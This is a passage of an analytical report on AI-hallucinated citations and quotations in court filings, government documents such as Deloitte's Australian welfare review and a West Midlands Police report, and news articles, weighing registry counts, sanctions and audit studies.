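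Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, but the best experiment on this point only partly supports him. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 drafting requests to eight ChatGPT models, each the free default at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They modelled the requests on real filings that had got people into trouble, and checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name belonged to a different case.

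GPT-3.5 invented about 25% of its citations. The best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take judges longer to check. If errors were independent, the chance that a brief with ten citations contains at least one invented citation would be about 12% at GPT-4o's rate and about 49% at GPT-5.1's. Real errors probably cluster, so the true figures would be lower.

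Liu and colleagues concluded in June 2026, before the lower third-quarter figure was available, that the problem was not yet correcting itself. The newest model in their study was already being replaced when most of the year's filings were written. Better models may well explain the decline in 2026, but they cannot explain the increase in 2025, when the free models people used were mostly far better than GPT-3.5. Cases more likely multiplied that year because many more people used the models and many more judges were looking for invented citations.

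### Lawyers and people without one

The most detailed breakdown available is Vaquill's, which uses the registry's data file as of October 2026. Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 (68%) were American, partly because American court records are easier to search. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases (59%), lawyers for 587 (39%), and others, such as expert witnesses, for about 20.

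Among American lawyers the number of entries rose every year:

| Year of decision | US entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 |

The first two figures are probably too low, since Charlotin began collecting only in 2025 and fewer judges were checking before then. The daily rate of lawyers' cases more than doubled from 2025 to 2026, and this rise is harder to dismiss because the registry existed for most of both years. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford CIS examined 114 cases and attributed 64 of the bad filings to the plaintiff and 35 to the defendant.

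The penalties are mostly small. Only 158 of the 587 entries involving lawyers include a dollar figure above $1, and the median of those is $3,000. The largest is $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, but Vaquill's count combines fines with orders to pay the other side's legal fees, so these amounts are not all fines. Courts imposed a professional sanction, such as a suspension, in 116 cases.

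The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate collection of UK cases. It grew from 76 entries in early September 2026 (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, Lee, 2026) to 100 by 28 October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee, 2026). Lee provisionally attributes 64% of the entries to litigants without a lawyer, including companies, and 18% to lawyers or their firms. The remaining 18% are mixed or unclear. Employment tribunals account for 24% of the entries and the High Court for 17%.

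When Lee wrote about his first case in February 2025, he knew of two or three in the country and expected better technology to have largely ended the problem by now. "I was proved wrong," he writes. His collection includes suspected and disputed cases, and the choice of criteria greatly affects the count. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 that involved undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). Lee added almost that many to his UK collection in eight weeks.

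### Judges, prosecutors and legal research tools

Critics of overtrust worried most about people in authority, and a few of them appear in these records. In November 2026 two High Court judges called a senior crown prosecutor's explanation of how she came to cite a nonexistent case "unsatisfactory". She was acting for the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales. The Guardian, as quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understood that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search. If so, she may not have set out to use a chatbot, since search engines now put such answers above the results.

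An American federal prosecutor filed a document with fabricated quotations and misstated rulings, then told the court that he had filed a draft by mistake, without mentioning that he had used AI. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the Justice Department's misconduct office found he had knowingly violated his duty to be honest with the court.

Police have also misused the tools. In one assault case, an officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother and asked it for the statement most likely to make a judge weep and to secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, but left the four-year sentence in place. The officer's request is closer to deliberate manipulation than to overtrust, which is a reason to read each of the Bureau's 25 cases before treating them as one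 kind of failure.

Judges' errors are rarer in the registry but more serious, because nobody else in the courtroom is there to catch them. In 2025 an American trial judge issued an order that relied on invented cases, and an appeal court set it aside, as Willison notes in *Trial Court Decides Case Based On AI-Hallucinated Caselaw*. That November, Colombia's Supreme Court quashed a judge's order that contained two false quotations. Charlotin lists the use of AI in that case as implied, so the court may not have established how the quotations arose.

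Specialist legal products have not removed the risk. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a research assistant that Westlaw sells to lawyers. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeal court, decided the case in April 2026 and said the danger remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Vaquill counted between 30 and 40 entries on American lawyers that name such a product, and about 57 that name ChatGPT or another GPT model. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) also found that chatbots were the usual tool.

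Those figures don't show which is safer, because nobody knows how many lawyers use each. But experiments have found that legal research products hallucinate too. Charlotin compared vendors' past and present marketing claims about hallucination and found that most had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

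### Whether the errors have become harder to see

If Bender was right that the errors left in newer models would be harder to notice, courts should see fewer fabricated citations and more real cases that are misquoted or cited for points they do not support, which people can catch only by reading the cases.

*A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote in February 2026 that AI errors in court filings now often take the form of false quotations or false statements of law. In the Delaware dispute *Leiske v. Kidd*, for example, the plaintiffs' brief attributed false quotations to real cases. When the defendants objected, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. A search of the corrected brief for nonexistent cases or false quotations would have found nothing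 wrong.

The registry gives a more mixed picture. It lists 50 decisions dated between 4 and 17 November 2025, with the type of error in each. A count of those entries gives:

| Type of error | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Invented material only | 18 |
| Invented material and a false quotation or misrepresented source | 21 |
| False quotation or misrepresented source only | 11 |

Three years after ChatGPT's release, 39 of the 50 cases still involved invented material. False quotations and misrepresentations were present in 32, but these errors are not new. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists seven misrepresented cases alongside ten invented ones. The sample is also small, covering only two weeks, and it predates the fall in cases during 2026. Charlotin records the error type for most entries, so a comparison by quarter should be possible. Until someone publishes one, the claim of a shift rests mostly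 on judges' impressions.

Charlotin will find fewer decisions if models now invent fewer cases, or if they make just as many errors but of a kind that judges overlook. His falling quarterly figures therefore fit his own explanation and Bender's prediction equally well.

Subtle errors are harder for software to catch, which makes the prediction at least plausible. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked AI systems to find them. Their best system, built on GPT-5, reliably caught nonexistent cases but missed about one in six misrepresented rulings and almost half of the wrong page references. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes even subtler errors, in which a model concedes a point the client did not need to give up or drops a strong argument. A brief with these errors may contain no false statements, and a court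 would then have no reason to comment on it.

The court record includes only errors that someone caught, so it cannot show what share of errors readers catch and is not enough on its own to test Bender's forecast.

### How many filings use AI

Courts do not count AI-assisted filings, so any rate has to rest on partial figures. The most useful are in Cohen-Sasson (2026). *The New Pro Se* analysed about 2.8 million civil cases filed in American federal courts between the 2008 and 2025 fiscal years, excluding prisoners' petitions. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer was 11.33% before ChatGPT's release and 16.94% afterwards, and had reached 22.3% by the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year. It was almost flat until late 2022, then rose by about three percentage points a year.

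Cohen-Sasson looked for stylistic traces of AI in complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. He used complaints written before ChatGPT to set the threshold. Some of these looked machine-written by chance, so he subtracted their share from his results. After that subtraction, 13.9% of the complaints written without a court form in two large categories of case looked AI-drafted. The complaints that looked AI-drafted cited more law than the others, but courts dismissed them more often (61.1% against 53.6%). AI may have made them worse, or people with weaker claims may have been more likely to use it.

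The average number of self-represented federal filings per quarter rose by 55% after ChatGPT's release, which is far too little to explain why the registry grew almost sevenfold in ten months. The rest of the growth must come from some mix of wider use of AI, more errors per use, closer checking by courts and Charlotin catching up with older decisions. The number of these filings can't be used to convert the registry's count into a rate, because the registry also covers state courts, lawyers and every later document in a case.

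Charlotin's own view is that there are not "that many cases, all things considered", and Cohen-Sasson's data allows a rough check on this. Federal courts receive about 151,000 new civil suits a year of the kind Cohen-Sasson analysed. Charlotin had recorded about 720 federal cases by June 2026, which would be less than half a percent of a year's suits even if all of them had fallen in a single year. Recorded hallucinations are thus rare relative to litigation as a whole. Hallucinations could still be common among AI-assisted filings, if few filings are AI-assisted or if courts miss most of the errors.

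Lawyers' use of AI has been measured only by surveys. Hicks cites one from the summer of 2026 in which 96% of law firms' summer associates, who are mostly students, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The share of users among these juniors cannot rise much further. According to Brinsa, a group at Stanford has looked for AI-assisted text in 127,518 complaints from four county courts in California and Oklahoma. That work may eventually do for state courts what Cohen-Sasson did for federal ones. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) notes that Oliver Roberts has proposed requiring courts to report AI-related sanctions to a central office. That would improve the count of caught cases but would not show how many filings were AI-assisted.

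A better method is to check citations directly instead of waiting for complaints, as has been done in science. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references in 2025 alone were hallucinated. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them. The share that goes unnoticed is probably higher in science than in court, where opponents have a motive to look up citations. But the same kind of audit should be possible for federal courts, whose filings are in one central system.

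Opposing lawyers also don't always catch invented citations, even though they have a motive to. American judges have begun to reprimand lawyers for failing to spot invented cases in the other side's briefs, and in at least two cases they refused to award such lawyers their fees or grant them relief, according to an ABA Journal report quoted by Currier (2026). Somebody eventually caught the error in each of those cases, but an error that both the opposing lawyer and the judge missed would go unrecorded.

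### Disputed origins and wrong decisions

The registry may also overcount, since some of its entries may not involve AI. Of the 587 entries involving American lawyers, 321 list the tool as "Implied" and another 145 as "Unidentified". Usually the judge saw a citation to a nonexistent case and inferred that AI had produced it.

In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in the brief for a criminal appeal. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked them properly and could not explain where they came from, but denied that anyone had used generative AI to write that section. The court removed the citations and referred her to its disciplinary counsel, but did not decide where the citations came from. A tracker run by the company Axis Intelligence listed the case as an AI incident, although its published rules exclude judgments that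 do not establish the source of a false citation. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) identified this entry and rightly adds that the lawyer's denial does not prove that AI was absent.

Errors that AI did not cause probably don't distort the totals for invented cases much. Liu and colleagues found an American court discussing a made-up citation as early as 2009, but they describe such inventions as rare before language models. Misrepresented sources are harder to attribute to AI, because lawyers have long stretched precedents, and Liu's system found citation errors in briefs written before language models existed. If errors are shifting from invention to misrepresentation, it will become steadily harder to tell which ones AI caused.

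The most serious harm would be a case decided wrongly because of an invented citation. The American trial order and the Colombian one come closest, and both became public because a higher court intervened. In most entries the judge noticed the problem before ruling, so the harm was wasted time and extra costs for the other side. Some judges have called this an enormous waste of their resources. These entries don't show that wrong decisions are rare, because a judge who doesn't notice an invented citation won't write an opinion about it.

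### Whether sanctions deterred lawyers

American courts have doubted that small penalties work. In February 2025 a court in Indiana said that lesser sanctions had failed to deter the conduct, and Liu and colleagues describe a general move towards heavier ones. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, an appeal court, fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts removed a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Other penalties remain mild. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

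Fines can do little about self-represented litigants, the largest group. Of the 29 in the November 2025 sample, only one had to pay anything, and that was $100. Judges are understandably reluctant to punish people who cannot afford a lawyer and who may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. These litigants are also unlikely to follow news about sanctions against lawyers.

Judges have punished lawyers for hiding invented citations at least as severely as for filing them. A Colorado lawyer received a suspension of a year and a day, most of it deferred, after he discovered invented cases before a hearing, did not tell the court and then blamed an intern. The Fifth Circuit wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian* that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. These decisions give lawyers a stronger reason to confess quickly than to check every citation beforehand,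 since a lawyer who confesses at once may escape with a warning.

*Leiske v. Kidd* most clearly shows that awareness of the risk is not enough to prevent invented citations. The lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's committee on AI and led its internal training. The firm had a written policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had taken its course on AI ethics. The lawyer left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and did not verify the cases himself. The judge fined him $2,500 and declined to order further training.

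Cases continued to multiply for more than two years after *Mata*, so the early fines clearly did not contain the problem. Sanctions may still have had an effect, since the decline in 2026 came after courts had grown stricter, but models also improved over the same period. Distinguishing these two causes would require separate quarterly figures for lawyers and self-represented litigants, because sanctions should mainly affect lawyers, while better models should help both groups. The published quarterly figures combine them.

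Willison correctly predicted that the story would spread widely, and Lexis lists 289 later decisions that cite *Mata*. He also hoped that it would make many lawyers careful. His own verdict on that hope may be too harsh, since he based it on a raw count of 116 cases. Hundreds of American lawyers have since been caught, but AI is now routine in the profession, and a great many others may have learned to check. Nobody knows whether invented cases became rarer per AI-assisted filing, so that part of the forecast cannot be scored. The stronger hope, that one notorious case would keep the mistake from becoming common, is not borne out. The registry has four American decisions involving lawyers from 2023 and 361 from roughly the first nine months of 2026.

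## Official inquiries and press investigations into government use

Judges write opinions about errors in court, so those errors are on record. A ministry that publishes a fabricated citation usually faces no opposing lawyer, so the error tends to be discovered only if an outsider looks up the source. The evidence about government therefore comes from separate investigations, mostly by journalists. Six cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough detail to compare. They involve a review of Australia's welfare penalties, two policy plans in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, two American health policy documents and an English police report. Some ended with a corrected document. In the most serious, police used a false claim to argue for barring football supporters from a match.

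### Corrections and refunds

The Australian case is the best documented, because two departments released their correspondence under freedom of information law. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* describes concerns that this system had cancelled some people's payments unlawfully.

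On 22 August 2025, seven weeks after the date on Deloitte's final report, a journalist sent the department a list of suspicious references that a welfare academic had noticed. Two were books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that they did not exist. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams also appeared to be invented. Deloitte had cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title. According to the journalist, Deloitte used the article to support advice on software design, although Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. Rishniw, the department's deputy secretary, asked Deloitte for an answer the same day in *Urgent response requested* (2025).

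Deloitte (2025) explained the errors in a letter to the Department of Finance. At the very end of the review, its team had asked a chatbot to shorten a summary of a Federal Court case. They had also given it their source list and draft citations and told it to complete the citations according to a style guide. The tools were ChatGPT and Deloitte's own chatbot, which ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues found GPT-3.5 far more prone to inventing citations than GPT-4o, but Deloitte did not specify which model handled the references.

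Asking a model to complete a citation can lead to the kind of guess that Kalai and colleagues describe, because a model that lacks the title must either leave it blank or make one up. The Carney reference fits this explanation well, since the journal, volume and year were right. The Crawford books fit less well because they did not exist, although she had written blog posts with similar titles, which the model may have turned into books. Formatting does not obviously explain why Deloitte relied on an article about welfare conditions for advice about software.

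Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client of the cause. Rishniw disputed this, writing that Deloitte's staff had apologised for poorly transcribed references and had never mentioned AI as the cause. She asked the firm to correct its account and repay the final instalment of A$97,587. Deloitte repaid the instalment, a little over a fifth of the roughly A$440,000 contract, as CFO Dive reported. The Department of Finance had learned of the errors from the press, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a statement by the Australian Greens, whose senators had questioned officials. By December the department was checking Deloitte's work for the rest of the public service, and the partner responsible for the report was leaving the firm, according to a newspaper story copied by Media Dragon (2025).

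Newfoundland and Labrador had two such cases in three months. In August 2025 the province published its Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools and colleges that had cost C$755,000 to produce. In September, Canada's public broadcaster reported that at least 15 citations in the plan were to sources that did not exist. One was a 2008 film called *Schoolyard Games*. According to Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025), the University of Victoria had made up the film for a style guide to show students how to format a citation. If a chatbot supplied the reference, it had probably learned the example from its training text without learning that the film was fictional.

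VOCM (2025) reported that the education minister, Bernard Davis, called it "preposterous" to think AI had generated the plan. After a change of government, his former department attributed the false citations to AI and hinted that the errors had arisen inside government. The two professors who chaired the project assumed the same, according to The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government*. The province took the plan off its website and hired an editing firm to check every reference. It first promised a corrected version within weeks, then delayed it until 2026.

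The other case was the province's health staffing plan, which Deloitte's Canadian firm wrote for nearly C$1.6 million. The Independent, a local news outlet, reported in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* that at least four of the plan's citations did not exist or appeared not to. Deloitte Canada replied that it had used AI only "to support a small number of research citations" and that it stood by its recommendations. According to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, the firm did not say whether it would offer a refund.

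The Washington Post examined the White House's May 2025 "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, which was prepared under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. At least 21 of the report's 522 footnotes linked to dead pages, and several of the studies it cited did not exist, according to *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026). The Post concluded that AI appeared to have generated some of the references. The dead links are weak evidence of fabrication, since websites often move or delete pages, but the nonexistent studies are much stronger evidence.

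### Decisions about grants and football supporters

A year later Kennedy's department faced a similar accusation in court, this time over a decision with immediate effects. In June 2026 it rewrote the rules for federal grants for preventing teenage pregnancy. Every recipient would have to teach "body literacy", which the department described as understanding how a healthy body works. By law, three-quarters of the money must go to programmes that rigorous evaluation has shown to work. The department conceded in the same documents that standards for teaching body literacy barely existed in the country.

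The department cited seven articles to support the idea. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the counties and charities that sued, looked up each one. Two did not exist. Three named real authors but credited their work to journals that had never published it, and the real articles with similar titles did not support the department's claims. For example, the department had cited a study of sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners as evidence about how adolescents make decisions. Most of these details come from Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), an unsigned article that quotes the court record. Vohnoutka's shorter account gives the same numbers.

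On 19 August, *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred the department from applying the new policy while the case continues. In the accompanying opinion, Judge Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He inferred the use of AI from the pattern of errors, much as other judges did in the many registry entries that Charlotin marks as "Implied". The department did not answer the Washington Post's request for comment, so the use of AI remains probable but unconfirmed.

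The department had cancelled nearly all the existing grants within days of announcing the new rules. The cancelled grants were worth about $67 million, according to Common Dreams. K-12 Dive reported that Cooper did not restore them because he was unsure his court had the power to do so. In Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs’ Reply in Support of Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay* (2026), the organisations suing said they were having to lay off experienced staff and start dismantling their programmes.

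This is the largest loss of public services in any of the six cases, but the false citations probably did not cause it. The department cancelled the grants to make way for a policy of promoting abstinence. If someone did use a chatbot, they may have been looking for support for a conclusion officials had already reached, which is a different failure from being misled by a fluent answer. The one clear effect of the false citations was to weaken the department's position in court.

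There is no doubt about the tool in the English case. Aston Villa, a Birmingham football club, was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. West Midlands Police wrote a report for the city's safety advisory group, which was considering whether to ban the visiting supporters. The police mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham, a London club, that never took place. The ban on visiting supporters went ahead.

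Press coverage of the police intelligence prompted Jones (2025), the policing minister, to write to the chief constable, Craig Guildford. Guildford gave evidence twice to a committee of MPs. The force told the committee that the mistake came from a Google search, and Guildford denied that it had used AI. He later wrote to apologise and said that the match had come from Microsoft's Copilot, as Sky Sports reported. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* notes that the admission came weeks after his denials.

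The government had already asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to investigate. The chief inspector sent early conclusions to the Home Secretary on 14 January 2026, in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). According to The National (2026), he found eight inaccuracies in the police report. The newspaper attributed only the invented match to Copilot. The police had also overstated how many Dutch officers were on duty at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam, and had claimed that the club's fans had links to the Israeli army. According to Westminster Brief, the Home Secretary told Parliament that the force had exaggerated the threat from the fans and understated the danger to them.

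Without the invented match, the police would still have presented a one-sided case, and the group might well have given the same advice. The inspector found signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief, according to Police Professional's *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*. This may explain why nobody looked up the fixture, which would have taken seconds. The officers may have trusted Copilot no more than any other source and found its answer convenient, which complicates the idea of overtrust. Even so, a confirmed hallucination reached the people deciding whether members of the public could attend an event, which makes this the clearest of the six cases for anyone worried about people's rights.

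### How the errors got past review

| Document | False material | Who exposed it | Evidence that AI was the cause | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland health staffing plan, May 2025 | At least 4 nonexistent articles | Journalists | Deloitte's admission | Citation corrections and new disclosure rules |
| US children's health report, May 2025 | Several nonexistent studies | Journalists | Inference from the references | A revised version |
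| Australian welfare review, July 2025 | Invented books, a wrong title, a faulty case summary | An academic and a journalist | Deloitte's admission | Partial refund and repeated corrections |
| Newfoundland Education Accord, August 2025 | At least 15 nonexistent sources | Journalists | The new government's admission | Removal from the website for checking |
| West Midlands Police report, autumn 2025 | An invented football match | MPs, journalists and inspectors | The chief constable's admission | Apology and an official inspection |
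| US teenage pregnancy grant rules, June 2026 | 2 nonexistent articles and 3 in the wrong journals | A lawyer for the other side | The judge's inference | Court order suspending the policy |

Outsiders drew attention to the errors in all six cases. These cases can't show how often internal review succeeds, because an error that a reviewer removes before publication never becomes a case. Such corrections rarely come to light, but Deloitte told the Department of Finance that its staff had caught some of the chatbot's mistakes and missed others. Without knowing how many they caught, nobody can judge how well the review worked. Internal bodies can also establish the facts once an error is known. For instance, the US Justice Department's ethics watchdog found that two of the department's own lawyers had misused AI, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications,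 lies to court* (2026).

Everyone on Deloitte's Australian team had received training in responsible use of AI, including the need to check its output against the sources. In September Deloitte wrote that staff had reviewed the output in line with this training. In a letter six weeks later (Deloitte, 2025), its Australian chief executive apologised to the employment department and accepted that staff had not followed appropriate review procedures. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless staff did review the output but fell well short of what the firm required.

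The safeguards also covered the wrong task. Before the work began, Deloitte proposed using a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the welfare system's computer code. The proposal set out the risks and how to reduce them, and the department assessed it and agreed. Nobody gave similar attention to formatting the references or shortening the court case summary, presumably because both looked like clerical work. The known errors were in the references and that summary. When Deloitte corrected the report, it added a disclosure about the code analysis, but its list of changes does not mention one about the other two tasks.

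The department didn't catch the errors either, although it had paid for the report and published it. Deloitte's chief risk officer had directed a full review before the firm reissued the document in September 2025. Even so, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the department replaced that version in February 2026 to make more corrections. Looking up a book or an article takes a few minutes, so difficulty can't explain so many missed errors. More likely, each person who handled the document assumed that someone else had checked the sources.

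Newfoundland's experience suggests that penalties for consultants can be hard to apply. When a resident complained about the health plan to the province's accounting regulator, it replied in May 2026 that it had no power to investigate, because it regulates the accounting firm Deloitte LLP and the province had hired Deloitte Inc., a separate consulting company. In *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*, Brake (2026) reports obtaining emails that show government staff cleared a draft press statement about the errors with Deloitte, which asked for a small edit. The minister rejected that draft and wrote her own. The health department says it consulted Deloitte only about the timing of the review. After the scandal, the province changed its rules on disclosing AI use in public contracts.

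A public servant would probably have faced consequences sooner than a consultant. A professor of public administration told Medicine Hat News (2025) that a Canadian government employee who submitted work based on false evidence would receive at least a reprimand. Consultants are less directly subject to that discipline, and the officials who hire them may be reluctant to check work they are paying experts to do.

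In half of the cases, the people responsible first offered an explanation other than AI. According to the department, Deloitte's staff blamed transcription. West Midlands Police blamed Google, and Davis ruled out AI before he knew how the errors had occurred. Each explanation failed under further questioning. If officials give similar answers under less scrutiny, the public record will list some hallucinations as ordinary mistakes. In the two American cases, ordinary mistakes could instead be listed as hallucinations, because nobody has confirmed that AI was involved.

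### Whether a few bad references matter

Officials defended most of these documents by arguing that the false references were few and did not affect the conclusions. Davis pointed out that investigators had found only 15 false sources among about 450 in the Education Accord, roughly 3%. That percentage describes the reference list fairly, but it gives every source the same weight.

The health staffing plan shows why some invented citations matter more than others. One invented article supported the claim that respiratory therapists reported more work and stress during the pandemic, which few people would dispute. Another supported the claim that paying staff to stay saves money in the medium and long term. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor listed as one of its authors, told The Independent that her team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for one. The claim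 about savings could affect how much a government decides to spend on retention.

The province's health department replied that the plan's lasting value lies in its model for forecasting staff numbers, which the false citations did not affect. This is a reasonable defence of the model, but the advice on incentives still lacks the evidence Deloitte claimed for it. The advice may still be correct, since other research could support it.

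Deloitte also said its corrections in Australia changed none of its findings, and the employment department kept the recommendations. A critic quoted in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) argued that nobody could trust recommendations built on a flawed and undisclosed method. He believed AI had done the core analysis, whereas Deloitte admitted using it only for the code, the references and one summary. If Deloitte's account is right, his objection goes too far, because much of the review concerned how the computer system worked, and a false book title does not alter that. The misuse of Carney's article is more worrying because it suggests that some citations never supported the text, a problem that correcting a title would not fix.

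The grant rules contained fewer errors in total than the Education Accord, but a much higher proportion of their references were faulty: five of seven. Those five concerned a teaching method for which the department had little other evidence.

### How common such errors are

A broader version of the same defence is that a few scandals mean little beside the enormous number of documents governments publish. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, June 2026) lists five occasions on which hallucinations had put governments in difficulty. Even fifty such cases would be a tiny share of official documents. The defence is right that exposed cases cannot establish that the problem is common, but they cannot establish that it is rare either, because outsiders have never checked the sources of most documents.

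The known cases are also unusual in ways that made discovery more likely. The American grant rules led to a lawsuit, the Australian report dealt with a welfare system that academics were already watching, and the football ban caused a national row. Officials write many internal briefings that have no footnotes and that outsiders never see. The invented match appeared in a document of roughly this kind, and it might have gone unnoticed if the real fixture had attracted less attention.

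The dates of the cases cannot reveal a trend either. All six documents appeared within about 14 months, but journalists had by then learned what to look for. The Independent investigated the health plan after the scandal over the Education Accord, and other newsrooms could easily have done the same with reports in their own countries. Under the framework of Mengesha and colleagues, government use is Unclassifiable, because neither the number of harmful errors nor the number of AI-assisted documents can be estimated within a useful range.

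A random audit would settle much of this at modest cost. Yin has already checked references in millions of scientific papers, and many government reports also have public reference lists. If auditors looked up every source in 300 randomly chosen reports and found no fabricated citations, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of reports contained any. If they found fabricated citations in 15 of the reports, the best estimate would be 5%. They wouldn't need to know who had used AI, but they would have to check older reports to learn how often people invent or garble references without it. The audit would miss false statements that have no reference, and it would catch misrepresented sources only if the auditors read them.

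Critics who warned that governments would pass on fluent falsehoods as fact were right. Deloitte and West Midlands Police have both admitted doing so, and the documents reached a national department and a public safety body. The record only partly supports the warning that this would lead governments to make harmful decisions. An invented match was part of the case for a ban that was imposed, but in none of the six cases is there good evidence that officials would have decided differently without the false material. Nobody can judge whether such errors are widespread or negligible in government until someone checks documents that were not already under suspicion.

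## Newsroom corrections and audits of AI answers about the news

The known newspaper corrections of AI mistakes cover only a few prominent cases, though journalism should have a better public record of these mistakes than government because newspapers routinely publish corrections and ministries seldom do. Tests of how chatbots answer questions about the news and counts of machine-written propaganda supply far more data, but they don't measure overtrust. A reporter who publishes a quotation invented by AI has relied on a tool that was wrong, whereas nobody has relied on the wrong answers a chatbot gives in a test. The owner of a fake news site may not trust the model at all.

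### Errors that newsrooms published

CNET, a technology site, began publishing personal finance articles written by an AI tool in November 2022. In January 2023, after the news site Futurism pointed out mistakes, CNET's editors reviewed all 77 articles and corrected 41. One article said that $10,000 saved at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in the first year, when it would earn $300. Many of the other corrections were minor, such as incomplete company names. Because CNET reviewed every article, we know what share needed correcting (53%), which we don't know for most later scandals.

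In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer printed a summer reading list in which ten of the 15 books did not exist. One was *Tidewater Dreams*, supposedly a novel by Isabel Allende. Both papers had bought the list as part of a supplement from King Features, a syndication company. The freelancer who wrote it admitted using AI and not checking the titles. The Sun-Times said its newsroom had neither written nor approved the section. As with Deloitte's Australian report, the buyers seem to have assumed that the supplier had done the checking.

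Some editors trusted contributors who did not exist. Sports Illustrated took down product reviews in November 2023 after Futurism found no trace of their authors, whose portraits were for sale on a site of AI-generated faces. In August 2025, WIRED and Business Insider withdrew articles by a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard, who was apparently made up. These look more like frauds against publishers than cases of someone believing a chatbot, and ordinary checks on a new writer might have stopped them.

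A case from February 2026 fits the definition of overtrust better. Ars Technica, another technology site, retracted an article that attributed invented quotations to Scott Shambaugh, a software developer. The reporter had used AI tools to extract quotations from Shambaugh's blog and had not checked them against the original. Judges now complain about a similar error, false quotations attributed to real court cases.

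A few scandals can't show how often newspapers print such errors. That depends first on how much AI text they publish. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) estimated that amount in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They used Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers put online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and about 4% as a mixture of human and machine writing.

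Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, but false alarms probably don't explain the result. Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when almost nobody used a chatbot. At that rate, false alarms would account for fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 news articles it flagged in 2025.

The researchers then checked the facts in 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human. They found at least one false claim in 41 of the first group and five of the second. Typical errors were fabricated quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events. If the 41% rate holds for all the AI-generated articles, the full sample included about 4,000 with a false claim, from a single summer. The estimate is rough, since checking 100 articles leaves a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Some of the gap between the two groups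 may also reflect which newspapers use AI, because a paper too short-staffed to write its own articles probably can't check them either. Even so, there were far fewer than 4,000 public corrections.

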